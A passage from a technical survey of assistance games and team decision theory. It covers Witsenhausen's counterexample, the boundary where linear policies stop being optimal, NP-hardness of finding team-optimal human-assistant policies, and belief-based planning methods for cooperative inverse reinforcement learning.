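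The guarantee is much stronger than any that holds for linear policies. In an example from Grover and colleagues, with k = 0.01 and σ = 500, the best linear cost is close to 1. A grid with spacing 9.92 costs 0.00089, almost all of it from rounding, and no pair can cost less than 0.00032. The grid is within a factor of three of the optimum, while the best linear policy costs over a thousand times as much as the grid. Mitter and Sahai had already shown in 1999 that this ratio can grow without limit. The guarantee also matters because there may be no efficient exact method. Discrete versions of the problem are NP-complete if the random quantities need not be Gaussian.

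### Where linear policies stop being optimal

Once the human's policy is fixed, the assistant's best response is to estimate x₁, so the search reduces to choosing a probability distribution for x₁. Wu and Verdú used this in 2011 to restate the problem in terms of optimal transport, the theory of the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. The quantity to minimize becomes k² times the squared distance the human has to move the distribution of x₀, plus the assistant's average squared error.

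The restated problem is still not convex, because of the assistant's estimation error. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two distributions x₁ comes from. An assistant that sees the coin can estimate x₁ at least as well as one that doesn't, so the error for the blended distribution is at least the average of the errors for the two. The transport cost is lowest when the state doesn't change, while the estimation error tends to be lower when the distribution is concentrated on a few points.

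For nearly six decades nobody knew exactly when a linear policy is optimal in this problem. Zhu's *From Optimal Transport to Optimal Quantization* (2026) studies whether the linear solution is stable against small changes. As Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, point out, stability of this kind doesn't rule out a better policy far away. They then settle the question. For each σ there is a threshold k_c, and the linear policy is optimal exactly when k ≥ k_c. If σ is at most 1/2, the threshold is zero and linear policies are always optimal. For larger σ,

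k_c = (2 − q)√(1 − q²),

where q is the number between 0 and 1 that satisfies σ²q(2 − q)(1 + q)² = 1. The threshold rises toward 2 as σ grows, and at σ = 5 it is about 1.98. The usual test case, with k = 0.2, is far below it.

One half of the proof considers states so extreme that they almost never occur. Suppose the human uses a linear policy with slope α, and pick a very large number T. The human now changes the policy only for x₀ above T, where x₁ becomes a single point cT. The assistant changes its policy only near cT, where it assumes that the human has chosen exactly that point. Gaussian states beyond T nearly all lie just above it, so in this rare event the new policies cost about k²(c − 1)²T², compared with k²(1 − α)T² under the old ones. The change is an improvement if

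c < 1 + √(1 − α).

It also has to avoid false alarms, because the assistant would make large errors if ordinary states often produced observations near cT. They do so rarely enough if

c > √(α² + 1/σ²).

When some c satisfies both conditions, the linear policy is not optimal. Lu and Li also show that when no such c exists, no pair of policies can beat the linear one. The proof uses an inequality that limits how much a non-Gaussian distribution can reduce the assistant's error for a given amount of transport.

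The theorem corrects two conclusions that researchers had drawn from numerical work. At k = 1 and σ = 1, *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* found a cost of 0.4185, the same as the linear cost to six decimal places, and concluded that linear policies are optimal there. The threshold at σ = 1 is about 1.57, so some nonlinear pair is strictly better at k = 1, though its advantage may be too small for a simulation to detect. Lu and Li searched at 106 parameter settings below the threshold and found an improvement at only 39. Zhao and colleagues concluded from simulations that linear policies are never optimal when σ² = 10, but by the theorem they are optimal there for every k above about 1.95.

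Below the threshold, the exact optimum is still unknown, including at k = 0.2 and σ = 5. Lu and Li show that in every optimal policy, the ratio x₁/x₀ keeps fluctuating as x₀ grows and never approaches a limit. The optimum has been so hard to write down because no formula built from finitely many polynomials, exponentials and logarithms behaves that way, and neither does a staircase with a finite number of steps. Neither form can therefore be exactly optimal, but how close an approximation can come remains open, and a staircase may perform almost as well as the optimum.

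Adding a second assistant can create several local minima even when all policies are linear. In the version that Zhu and Başar study, the human's action informs one assistant, whose action then informs the second. At the usual parameter values, their search over linear policies found three local minima. The best has a cost of 0.901, and in it the human and the first assistant share the work of making the state easier to estimate. The other two each have a cost of 0.958. In one, the human cancels nearly all of the state, and in the other, the human and the first assistant leave almost everything to the second. As σ² increases, the best policies change abruptly at about 21.9 and again at about 28.2, because a different local minimum becomes the lowest at each point.

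### A payoff for which linear signaling is optimal

Changing only the objective can make a problem with the same information structure tractable, so the information structure alone does not explain the difficulty. Suppose the assistant has to guess the person's favorite height θ instead of matching the height the person set. The person chooses an action a and incurs a penalty of k(a − θ)². The assistant sees a plus noise, chooses b, and incurs a penalty of (b − θ)². Both θ and the noise are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the person and the assistant minimize the sum of the two penalties.

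One can find the team-optimal pair here without searching. Let P be the average of a². Then two inequalities hold for every human policy, linear or not.

The first, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, limits how well the action can track the preference. The average of aθ can be at most √P, so

E[(a − θ)²] = P − 2E[aθ] + 1 ≥ (√P − 1)².

The second comes from Shannon's theory. An action with average square P, seen through noise of variance 1, can convey at most ½ log₂(1 + P) bits. Describing θ with a mean squared error of D takes at least ½ log₂(1/D) bits, which is the rate-distortion bound for a Gaussian quantity. Therefore

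E[(b − θ)²] ≥ 1/(1 + P).

Adding the two, no pair of policies can cost less than the minimum over P of

k(√P − 1)² + 1/(1 + P).

The linear policy a = λθ with λ = √P gives equality in both inequalities if the assistant makes the best estimate, so no nonlinear pair of policies does better than the best linear pair.

The only number left to choose is λ. With k = 1, the cost (λ − 1)² + 1/(1 + λ²) is lowest at λ ≈ 1.20, where it is about 0.450. A human who acts directly on their preference has λ = 1, which gives a cost of 0.5. The team-optimal human therefore exaggerates. Someone who would like the desk 10 centimeters above average sets it about 12 above, because a larger movement is easier to distinguish from the noise. The exaggeration adds 0.04 to the cost but reduces the assistant's squared error from 0.5 to 0.41.

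As with the paperclips, one adjustment by the human achieves nearly all the available gain, even with a simple assistant. A literal assistant assumes that a equals θ and so sets b to half of what it sees. The human's best response to that assistant is exactly λ = 1.2, which gives a cost of 0.45, within 0.0002 of the optimum.

The problem is nevertheless not convex. If k is only 0.1, distorting the action adds little to the cost, and the best λ rises to about 1.90, for a total cost of 0.30. But a swapped code also exists with λ ≈ −1.14, in which a person who wants a high desk sets a low one and the assistant reverses the sign. Its cost is 0.89, and it is both person-by-person optimal and a local minimum among linear pairs. A designer who started near the swapped code and made only small improvements would stay there. The lower bound shows that the swapped code is not optimal, because it applies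 to all pairs and only the better code reaches it. One can therefore sometimes solve a nonconvex problem exactly by finding a bound and a pair of policies that meets it.

Rounding helps in Witsenhausen's problem but does harm here. If the human's action reveals only whether θ is positive or negative, the assistant's mean squared error is at least 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363. The mean squared difference between the action and θ is at least as large, so with k = 1 the total is at least about 0.727. In Witsenhausen's problem, the assistant has to match x₁, which the human can move to a value that is easier to recognize. Here the assistant has to match θ, which the human cannot move, so rounding the action only discards information about θ.

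Expanding Witsenhausen's term (x₁ − u₂)² gives a product of the two members' actions, while (b − θ)² contains no product of a and b. Bansal and Başar studied a family of such problems in 1987 and, as Lu and Li report, proved that linear policies are optimal when the cost contains no such product. Ajorlou and Jadbabaie mention another problem in this group, the Gaussian test channel, which has Witsenhausen's information structure but a different cost. In an assistance game, it therefore matters whether the assistant has to serve the human's preference directly or coordinate with what the human has just done. Bansal and Başar's result depends on Gaussian assumptions, however. In the paperclip example, the reward also contains no product of the two members' choices, but a linear policy is not available because each member has only three options.

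The difficulty also depends on how the designer accounts for uncertain outcomes. Rotkowitz showed that linear policies become optimal in Witsenhausen's own problem, and easy to find, if the designer minimizes a worst-case ratio of cost to disturbance instead of the expected cost. Grover and colleagues object that this guards against events that practically cannot happen, such as a state and a noise that combine in the worst way for the chosen policy. A designer who knows roughly how large the noise usually is can do far better by rounding. They add that even if the designer knows only a bound on the size of the noise, and plans for the worst combination of state and noise within that bound, rounding can outperform linear policies by an arbitrarily large factor.

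## How hard the best pair is to compute

Finding the team-optimal pair can be hard even in one-round games like the kitchen example, where there is no noise and each member has a finite list of actions. The designer knows the prior and every reward, so the only difficulty is computing the pair.

### Counting the policies

Suppose there are n preferences, h human actions and m assistant actions. A human policy picks one of h actions for each preference, and an assistant policy picks one of m responses to each human action. The number of pairs is

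hⁿ × mʰ.

The kitchen had 2² × 2² = 16 pairs. With 20 dishes, 10 first moves and 10 preparations, there are 10³⁰.

A designer can skip most of the pairs, because each member's best response is easy to compute. Given the assistant's policy, the human can try every action for each θ and keep the one with the highest reward. Given the human's policy, the assistant can use Bayes' rule to find the best response to each action. The designer therefore only has to search one member's policies, which leaves 10¹⁰ assistant policies in the larger kitchen. If the human has only two actions, a computer can check all m² assistant policies even when m is in the thousands. A game with only two or three preferences is also easy to search, because the human has few policies. The search becomes infeasible only when there are many preferences and many human actions.

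### From covering sets to choosing policies

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm finds the best pair in every game unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. Their proof starts from an older problem, maximum coverage. Given a collection of sets and a number k, the task is to choose k of the sets that together contain as many elements as possible. A city that can afford k ambulance stations faces this problem if it wants as many homes as possible within ten minutes of a station.

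Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that even approximate answers are hard to find. For any small δ > 0, it is NP-hard to distinguish collections in which some k sets contain every element from collections in which no k sets contain more than a fraction 1 − 1/e + δ of the elements, where 1 − 1/e is about 63.2%. An algorithm that always covered at least 64% of the maximum could tell the two kinds of collection apart.

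Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any such problem into an assistance game:

- each element becomes a preference, and all preferences are equally likely;
- the human has k actions;
- each set becomes an assistant action;
- the reward is 1 if the assistant's set contains the human's element and 0 if it does not, whatever the human did.

Suppose a cook has six dishes in mind and two equally useful first moves. The assistant knows three preparations. One suits dishes 1, 2 and 3, another suits 4, 5 and 6, and the third suits 2, 3, 4 and 5. The assistant can respond to each first move with only one preparation, so their joint plan can include at most two of the three.

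The proof requires showing that good sets give good policies and vice versa. Any k sets, numbered 1 to k, give a pair of policies. If the human's element is in at least one of the sets, the human takes the action whose number matches the lowest-numbered set containing it. The assistant responds to action i with set i. The pair then earns 1 exactly when one of the k sets contains the element, so the expected reward equals the fraction of elements covered.

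In the other direction, an assistant that does not randomize has one response to each of k actions, so it uses at most k sets. The pair of policies earns nothing when θ lies outside these sets, however the human acts, so its expected reward is at most the fraction they cover. If the assistant randomizes, the designer can replace its policy with the best fixed response to each action, which earns at least as much and takes polynomial time to find.

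The best possible reward therefore equals the best possible coverage, and a pair that earns 64% of the best reward yields sets that cover at least 64% of the maximum. So it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the team-optimal reward above 1 − 1/e. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend this limit to members who learn by playing many rounds, under the added assumption that fast randomized algorithms cannot solve NP-complete problems.

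### An algorithm that reaches the limit

A polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 63.2% of the best possible value. The simplest candidate is the greedy method, which picks the most useful response first and then keeps adding whichever helps most. In the six-dish kitchen, it starts with the preparation that suits four dishes. Either of the others adds only one more, for a total of five. The two preparations that suit three dishes each would together serve all six.

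Greedy choice can't do much worse than this when the human's actions are equally useful. Whenever the greedy method serves fewer dishes than the best k responses together, at least one of those k would close at least 1/k of the gap, and the greedy method's next pick closes at least as much. After k picks, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the optimum, which is always less than 1/e. For two actions, this guarantees at least 75% of the optimum, and greedy choice reaches 83% in the example.

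The argument works because a new response adds less when the assistant already has more good ones. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that it holds in every one-round assistance game, including games in which the human's action also affects the reward. They describe the assistant's policy as a set S of pairs (a_H, a_A), each of which means that the assistant responds to a_H with a_A. The set may contain only one pair for each human action, a kind of constraint known as a partition matroid. A human who knows the policy picks the most rewarding pair, so the policy is worth

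V_θ(S) = max r(a_H, a_A; θ), over all pairs (a_H, a_A) in S.

A new pair increases this value only if it is better than the best pair already in S. A larger set that contains S has a best pair that is at least as good, so adding the new pair increases its value by the same amount or less. The property still holds when the designer averages over θ.

When human actions also do useful work, however, the greedy method can fall below 63%. Suppose soup and salad are equally likely. On soup evenings, heating stock is worth 10 if the cook started with the onion and 9 if the cook started with the tomato. On salad evenings, mixing a dressing is worth 9 if the cook started with the onion. Every other combination is worth 0. The greedy method first has the assistant respond to the onion with stock, because that is worth the most. The onion can then no longer signal salad, and starting with the tomato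 is worth nothing on salad evenings. The pair earns 10 on soup evenings and 0 on salad evenings, or 5 on average. If the tomato meant soup and the onion meant salad, they would earn 9 every evening.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid this problem by delaying the commitment. Their algorithm gives each pair (a_H, a_A) a weight between 0 and 1, so that the weights for each human action add up to at most 1. If all rewards are 0 or 1, it scores the weights for each θ by

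min{1, total weight of the pairs that earn 1}.

This score is concave, so a search that improves the weights step by step does not get stuck at a poor local optimum. The algorithm then randomly draws one response to each human action, using the resulting weights as probabilities.

The score can exceed the random draw's chance of success, but only by a limited factor. Suppose the human has two actions, and for each, half the weight is on a response that suits θ. This counts as a sure success in the score, but the chance that at least one of two independent draws suits θ is only 3/4. If the same total weight is spread evenly over k actions, the chance is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which never falls below 1 − 1/e. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues draw the responses with a more elaborate method that gives the same guarantee. To handle rewards between 0 and 1, they list the possible rewards in order and apply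 the same score to each step, according to whether the policy includes a pair at least that good. In the soup and salad example, the best weights already give the best policy, so the draw doesn't reduce the reward.

### Too few usable actions

The hardness in the proof comes from having too few distinguishable actions. It cannot come from the dual role of human actions, because the human's action has no effect on the reward in the proof, so the human never has to choose between a useful action and an informative one. With a separate action for every preference, the human could identify θ exactly and the assistant could look up the best response. A separate action for every response would also be enough, because the human could request the right one. With fewer actions, some preferences have to share an action, and the designer has to decide which. Compressing a signal into a few codewords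 with as little distortion as possible is a similar task, and it is also NP-complete, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986) note in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*.

A real cook has many distinguishable actions, such as picking up any one of a hundred ingredients, but the dual role can make most of them unusable as signals. Any game from the coverage proof can be extended with any number of extra human actions that earn 0 whatever θ is and however the assistant responds. The human could then identify every preference exactly, perhaps by ruining a different ingredient for each dish, but those signals would earn nothing because no dinner would get made.

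The problem is just as hard with the extra actions. Wherever the human's policy uses one, the designer can replace it with one of the original k actions without lowering the reward, which was already 0 there. The best possible reward is the same as in the original game, and any pair that earns 64% of it in the larger game can be converted into one that earns at least as much in the original. Finding a pair that earns more than 63.2% of the best possible reward is therefore still NP-hard, even when the human has a thousand times as many actions as preferences.

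Suppose that using an extra action reduces the reward by only 20%, rather than to 0, that each preference has its own extra action, and that some response suits each preference. The human can then always identify θ, and the pair earns at least 80% of the optimum without any search. Finding the exact optimum is still NP-hard, because the designer has to decide which preferences to signal with the k penalty-free actions. The best reward is 0.8 plus 0.2 times the largest fraction of elements that k sets can cover, so computing it would also solve maximum coverage.

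### Other hard team problems

Complexity theorists had already shown that teams can be hard to optimize even when their members cannot signal to each other. *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1982) considers two members who see different things and must make compatible decisions without communicating. Determining whether some pair of policies always succeeds takes polynomial time if each member has two options, but is NP-complete once one of them has three.

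Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, showed that minimizing expected cost is NP-hard even when each decision maker has only two options. In their example, two sensors each send one bit to a center, which raises an alarm only if both bits are 1. Finding the sensor rules that produce the fewest errors is NP-complete, even if someone who saw both sensors' measurements would never make a mistake. The problem becomes easy if the measurements are independent given whether there is a real threat, because each sensor then needs only a threshold, and there are few thresholds to try.

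Each sensor has information the other lacks, which makes their problem hard. In a one-round assistance game, only the human has private information. If the assistant could not see the human's action, it would have to respond the same way every time, and the designer could try all m responses. Tsitsiklis and Athans likewise found that the problem of compatible decisions is easy when one member's observation reveals the other's. A one-round assistance game is therefore hard only because the assistant sees the human's action, which also lets the pair do better than they could with a fixed response.

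Chu and Halpern (2001), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games with Common Payoffs*, give a simple proof of hardness for teams whose members both have private information. They start from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. Each clause lists three alternatives, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true", and holds if at least one of them does. In their game, nature picks a clause and one of its alternatives at random. One player sees only the variable in that alternative and declares it true or false. The other sees only the clause and picks one of its alternatives. Both receive 3 if the pick matches nature's and the declaration makes that alternative true, and 0 otherwise. The second player matches nature a third of the time, so the expected payoff is at most 1, and the players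 can reach 1 only if the formula is satisfiable.

Chu and Halpern point out that the difficulty depends on nature's random move. Without it, the players could look for the largest payoff and take the actions that lead to it. The difficulty also depends on how the designer describes the game. Given a table of every pair of policies, like the one for the kitchen, a computer only has to find the largest entry, but that table can be exponentially larger than the description of the game.

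The dual role contributes directly to the hardness of the discrete Witsenhausen problem, in which the state, the noise and both members' actions are whole numbers. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved it NP-complete by starting from a puzzle about dividing triples of elements into three families, so that triples in the same family never overlap and one family covers every element. In their construction, mismatches are penalized so heavily that the assistant must always recover the state exactly. Penalties also keep the human from moving any state by more than 1, so the possible moves are −1, 0 and +1, one for each family. If the human moved the states of two overlapping triples by the same amount, the noise would make the assistant confuse them. A solution with a low enough total penalty exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

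Even a rough approximation can be hard to find here. In *On the Inapproximability of the Discrete Witsenhausen Problem*, Olshevsky (2019) represents each state as a point in a network and the human's correction as that point's color. Connected points need different colors, or the assistant will confuse them. With n equally likely states and at most n² equally likely noise values, it is NP-hard to guarantee a solution within a factor of n^(2−ε) of the optimum, for any ε > 0. A polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor of n¹¹.

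These hardness results differ from the 63% guarantee partly because they measure costs instead of rewards. If one pair of policies fails 0.1% of the time and another fails 1% of the time, their rewards differ by less than one percent, but the second pair has ten times the cost of the first. Olshevsky also notes that the hardness results have no implications for Witsenhausen's original Gaussian problem, where rounding to a regular grid always comes within a constant factor of the optimum.

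The problem appears to stay hard even without whole numbers, although linear programming is much easier than integer programming. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied static teams with continuous observations and decisions and a loss that never changes abruptly. They showed that an algorithm can approximate the lowest loss for all such teams, in time that grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks, if and only if P = NP.

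Games with many steps can be harder still. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved that Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, even with two members and fewer steps than states. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. In their proof, each member receives the coordinates of one square on an exponentially large board, bit by bit, and must then name a tile for it. The members can avoid penalties only if their answers always fit a single valid tiling of the whole board, so finding good policies means solving the tiling puzzle. Theorists have proved that P and NEXP differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for Dec-POMDPs, even if P = NP. However, the proof gives each member a location that the other does not see, which cannot happen in an assistance game.

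A separate channel does not always remove the difficulty. In *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, Liu, You and Zhang (2026) study Dec-POMDPs in which agents decide at each step what to tell one another, with a penalty for communicating. They show that finding the best policies for acting and communicating can be intractable if the information structure is nonclassical to begin with.

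### What worst-case hardness leaves open

An NP-hardness proof rules out an algorithm that is fast and correct on every instance, unless P = NP. But it is weak evidence about the difficulty of the games a designer is likely to meet. Tsitsiklis and Athans acknowledged that average performance may matter more in practice, though it is harder to analyze. Chu and Halpern pointed to recent successes in solving NP-complete problems.

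Many assistance games also have structure that the hard instances lack. Suppose that the preferences lie along a line, as desk heights do, that each response suits a range of neighboring preferences, and that the human has k equally useful actions. A computer can then find the best k ranges quickly by working from one end of the line to the other. Tsitsiklis and Athans found a similar method for two team members who measure the same quantity with limited errors.

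NP-hardness also leaves open how far beyond polynomial time a hard problem goes. To address this, researchers have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as a polynomial times 2 raised to an exponent of order n·log log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, found by an internal Claude model.

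The new running times exceed every polynomial, so P versus NP remains open and the NP-hardness results for teams still hold. The 63.2% limit does not depend on ETH. But claims that rely on ETH to show that finding the best pair takes exponential time lose their support. For example, Chu and Halpern's construction turns a formula into a game only a constant factor larger, so together with ETH it would have implied that some of these games take exponential time to solve. That argument no longer works, although another might still prove the conclusion.

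The refutation does not make any assistance game easier to solve in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

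## Planning over what the assistant believes

In an assistance game that lasts many steps, the human's and the assistant's policies can each depend on everything that has happened so far, so the game looks much harder than one evening in the kitchen. A method from control theory makes the planning problem much smaller by using the fact that θ is the only thing the human and the assistant do not both know.

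### An imagined coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012), in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, divide what a team knows into common information, which every member has, and private information. They imagine a coordinator that has only the common information. The coordinator cannot choose an action that depends on something only one member knows, so it gives each member a rule, called a prescription, for using their private information.

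Suppose two cooks in separate kitchens each have to decide whether to bake or fry. Both know whether guests are coming, and each knows whether their own oven works. A policy has to cover all four combinations of guests and oven, so each cook has 2⁴ = 16 policies and the pair has 256. The coordinator knows whether guests are coming, so it only has to tell each cook what to do that evening with a working oven and with a broken one. Each cook has four such rules, which makes 16 pairs for each kind of evening. Rules for evenings with guests have no effect on evenings without them, so the coordinator can treat the two separately and check 32 pairs instead of 256.

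When the task has many steps, the coordinator faces a POMDP. Its actions are the rules it gives the members, its observations are whatever becomes common knowledge, and the hidden state includes the members' private information. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every set of policies for the members corresponds to a coordinator strategy that performs equally well in expectation, and vice versa, so an optimal strategy for the coordinator gives the members optimal policies. Nobody has to act as the coordinator during the task, because each member can work out from the common information what the coordinator would prescribe.

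Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied this method to assistance games in 2016. They suggest that the solution might help train people to be better teachers, even though nobody can program a human to follow the coordinator's strategy.

### What the coordinator has to keep track of

In an assistance game, the common information is the states of the world and both members' past actions. The assistant has no private information, so the coordinator can just give it an action. The human's private information is θ, so the human's rule, δ, maps each possible θ to an action.

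The hidden state is then the pair (s, θ), which has |S|·|Θ| possible values, where |S| is the number of world states and |Θ| the number of preferences. With 100 states and 20 preferences, there are 2,000 possibilities at every step. In a general Dec-POMDP, the coordinator also has to consider everything each member might have observed in private, and the number of such histories grows exponentially with time.

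The coordinator sees exactly what the assistant sees, so they have the same belief about θ. A POMDP always has an optimal policy that depends on the past only through the belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that every assistance game has a team-optimal pair of policies in which the assistant needs only the current state and its belief, and the human needs only those two things and θ. The human and the assistant can ignore the rest of the history only if both do. Nayyar and colleagues point out that if one member's policy uses the whole history, the other may need it too to predict what that member will do.

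The human's best action can depend on the assistant's belief even though the human knows θ. In the kitchen, starting with the onion is worth 1 and the right preparation is worth 4. Let p be the probability that the assistant assigns to soup. If the onion means soup and the tomato means salad, the pair earns 4 + p on average. With the opposite code it earns 4 + (1 − p). With a rule that ignores θ, the pair earns at most 1 + 4·max(p, 1 − p), which is never more than it earns with the better code. The coordinator should therefore assign the onion to whichever dish the assistant thinks more likely. A human who wants soup should start with the onion if the assistant expects soup, but with the tomato if the assistant expects salad.

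### Why one preference cannot be planned alone

After the human takes action a_H under the rule δ, the assistant rules out every preference for which δ prescribes something else and rescales the rest:

b′(θ) = b(θ) / Σ b(θ′) if δ(θ) = a_H, and b′(θ) = 0 otherwise,

where the sum is over all θ′ with δ(θ′) = a_H. The new belief depends on the whole rule as well as on the action the assistant saw.

Suppose the human follows the better code, and a designer changes only what the human does on soup evenings, from onion to tomato. The human now starts with a tomato every evening, so seeing one leaves the assistant's probability of soup at 60%, and it heats stock. Salad evenings earn 0 instead of 4, even though the human acts the same on those evenings as before. A designer who plans this way cannot choose the best action for one preference without deciding what the human does for the others. In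 some other information structures, beliefs do not depend on policies in this way, and team members have no reason to signal.

The coordinator therefore has to choose among complete rules. With |A_H| human actions and |A_A| assistant actions, there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules for the human, and the coordinator can combine each with any assistant action. With 20 dishes, 10 human actions and 10 assistant actions, it has 10²¹ options at every step, which is far too many to go through even though the hidden state is small.

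### Fixing the assistant's plan first

In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) avoid searching through the human's rules by fixing the assistant's plan and then letting the human respond to it.

A plan σ consists of an action a_A to take now and a function v that says how to continue after each possible human action. Each continuation v(a_H) is itself a plan for the remaining steps. Let α_σ(s, θ) be the expected reward of following σ from state s when the preference is θ. A Bellman update calculates the value of a plan from the values of its continuations, so a planner can start at the last step and work backward. If the human follows the rule δ, the update is

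α_σ(s, θ) = R(s, δ(θ), a_A; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, δ(θ), a_A) · α_v(δ(θ))(s′, θ).

On the right-hand side, the rule appears only as δ(θ), the action for this one preference. What the human would do with other preferences no longer matters, because the plan already fixes how the assistant will respond to each action. The best rule therefore picks the best action for each θ separately, and the update becomes

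α_σ(s, θ) = max over a_H of [ R(s, a_H, a_A; θ) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A) · α_v(a_H)(s′, θ) ].

No other rule gives a higher value for any θ, so the planner can discard the others whatever the assistant believes. Malik and colleagues study a version in which the reward depends only on the state. They prove that the search still finds an optimal policy and show that each step takes less time and memory by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

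The modified update works because the human knows both the state and θ. Knowing θ lets the human choose a separate action for each of its values. Malik and colleagues also show that the human does not have to choose perfectly. The planner can use any known rule for how the human chooses, as long as the choice depends only on how much each action is worth.

In the kitchen, the assistant has four plans, and the human's best response to each gives these values.

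| Assistant's plan | Value if soup | Value if salad | Average when soup is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion means soup, tomato means salad | 5 | 4 | 4.6 |
| Tomato means soup, onion means salad | 4 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Always heat stock | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Always mix a dressing | 1 | 5 | 2.6 |

The planner compares four plans instead of sixteen pairs of policies. It can permanently drop "always heat stock" because the first plan is at least as valuable for either dish. Unlike a designer who improves one policy at a time, the planner cannot get stuck with "always heat stock", because it evaluates each plan assuming the human has already adapted to it.

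### Cooking with up to six recipes

Malik and colleagues tested the modified update on a cooking task. At each step, the human and the assistant can each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. They earn 1 if they end up with exactly the ingredients for the recipe the human wants, and 0 otherwise. The assistant starts by believing all recipes are equally likely. In the 2018 experiments, finding an optimal policy with two ingredients took the following times.

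| Number of recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | Ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The computer had 16 GB of memory, and a newer one could handle somewhat larger problems. But the human has three possible actions, so each additional recipe triples the number of human rules, and the standard update would soon run out of memory again. Even with three recipes, which give only 27 human rules, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster than the standard one. The speedup is presumably this large because unnecessary plans at one step multiply the number of plans at the step before.

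For larger problems, Malik and colleagues applied the same idea to POMCP, an approximate method that estimates the value of actions by simulating many possible futures. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, the modified method earned an average of 0.63, compared with 0.43 for the original, though the results varied widely. One of the problems they solved had about 10¹⁰ states.

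In the solutions, the human signals by doing nothing. Suppose a sandwich takes one unit of meat and two of bread, and tomato soup takes one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The assistant starts with meat, which both recipes need. A human who acts as if alone might start with meat or bread for a sandwich, or with any of the three ingredients for soup. If this human picks at random among the ingredients for the dish and the assistant sees bread, the probability of a sandwich rises only from 50% to 60%. In tests with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, an assistant that assumed the human acted this way sometimes failed to complete the right dish, in the worst case about half the time.

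In the optimal solution, the human makes tomatoes if they want soup and waits if they want a sandwich. The assistant knows that the human would have made tomatoes for soup, so it takes waiting to mean a sandwich, and the pair makes the right dish every time. Waiting would delay a human cooking alone, but it doesn't delay the team, because both members can make bread at the second step and finish the sandwich as early as they could have otherwise. Malik and colleagues explain that the human waits because preparing an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the assistant. But if both already knew that soup always starts with tomatoes, making bread would identify a sandwich just as well. Waiting is therefore only one signal that would work, and the pair still has to agree to use it.

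### What remains hard

Finding the best pair is NP-hard even in one round, as Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved, and the modified update does not contradict this. It removes the exponential dependence on the number of preferences, but a plan still has to include a continuation for every human action. If there are K possible continuations, there are

|A_A| · K^|A_H|

plans to consider. In a one-round game, each continuation is just a single response, which still leaves the 10¹⁰ assistant policies of the larger kitchen.

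The number of plans grows even faster when the task is longer. With two ingredients, each member of the cooking team has three actions. If the planner starts with 3 plans for the last step and discards none, it has 3 · 3³ = 81 plans for the last two steps and about 1.6 million for the last three. With a third ingredient, those numbers become 4, 1,024 and more than four trillion. In practice, the planner discards many plans, but Malik and colleagues found that adding ingredients slowed it much more than adding recipes. With three ingredients, the modified update took five seconds, and the standard one had not finished after two hours.

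POMDPs are also hard in their own right. *A Novel Point-based Algorithm for Multi-agent Control Using the Common Information Approach* (2023) notes that single-agent POMDP methods can solve the coordinator's problem in principle, but that even single-agent POMDPs are not easy to solve. Point-based methods calculate values only for a selection of beliefs. Malik and colleagues adapted one to assistance games and proved that its error is at most

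(R_max − R_min) · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards and ε is the largest distance from any belief that can arise to the nearest selected one. The error shrinks as the selection becomes denser, but with many preferences, a dense selection can require an enormous number of beliefs. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still described planning over beliefs in 2026 as too slow for an assistant that has to compute its strategy while working with someone.

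*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) shows that any POMDP becomes a two-member team problem if you add a dummy member with only one action. Team problems in general are therefore at least as hard as POMDPs, no matter how much information the members share. This argument does not apply directly to assistance games, in which θ is the only hidden quantity and never changes.

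### When the human is uncertain too

So far the human has known everything that matters. Now suppose the cook wants soup only if the stock is still good. The cook has smelled it and is fairly sure it is good, but the assistant cannot smell. The cook still knows everything the assistant knows, but neither knows the full state of the world.

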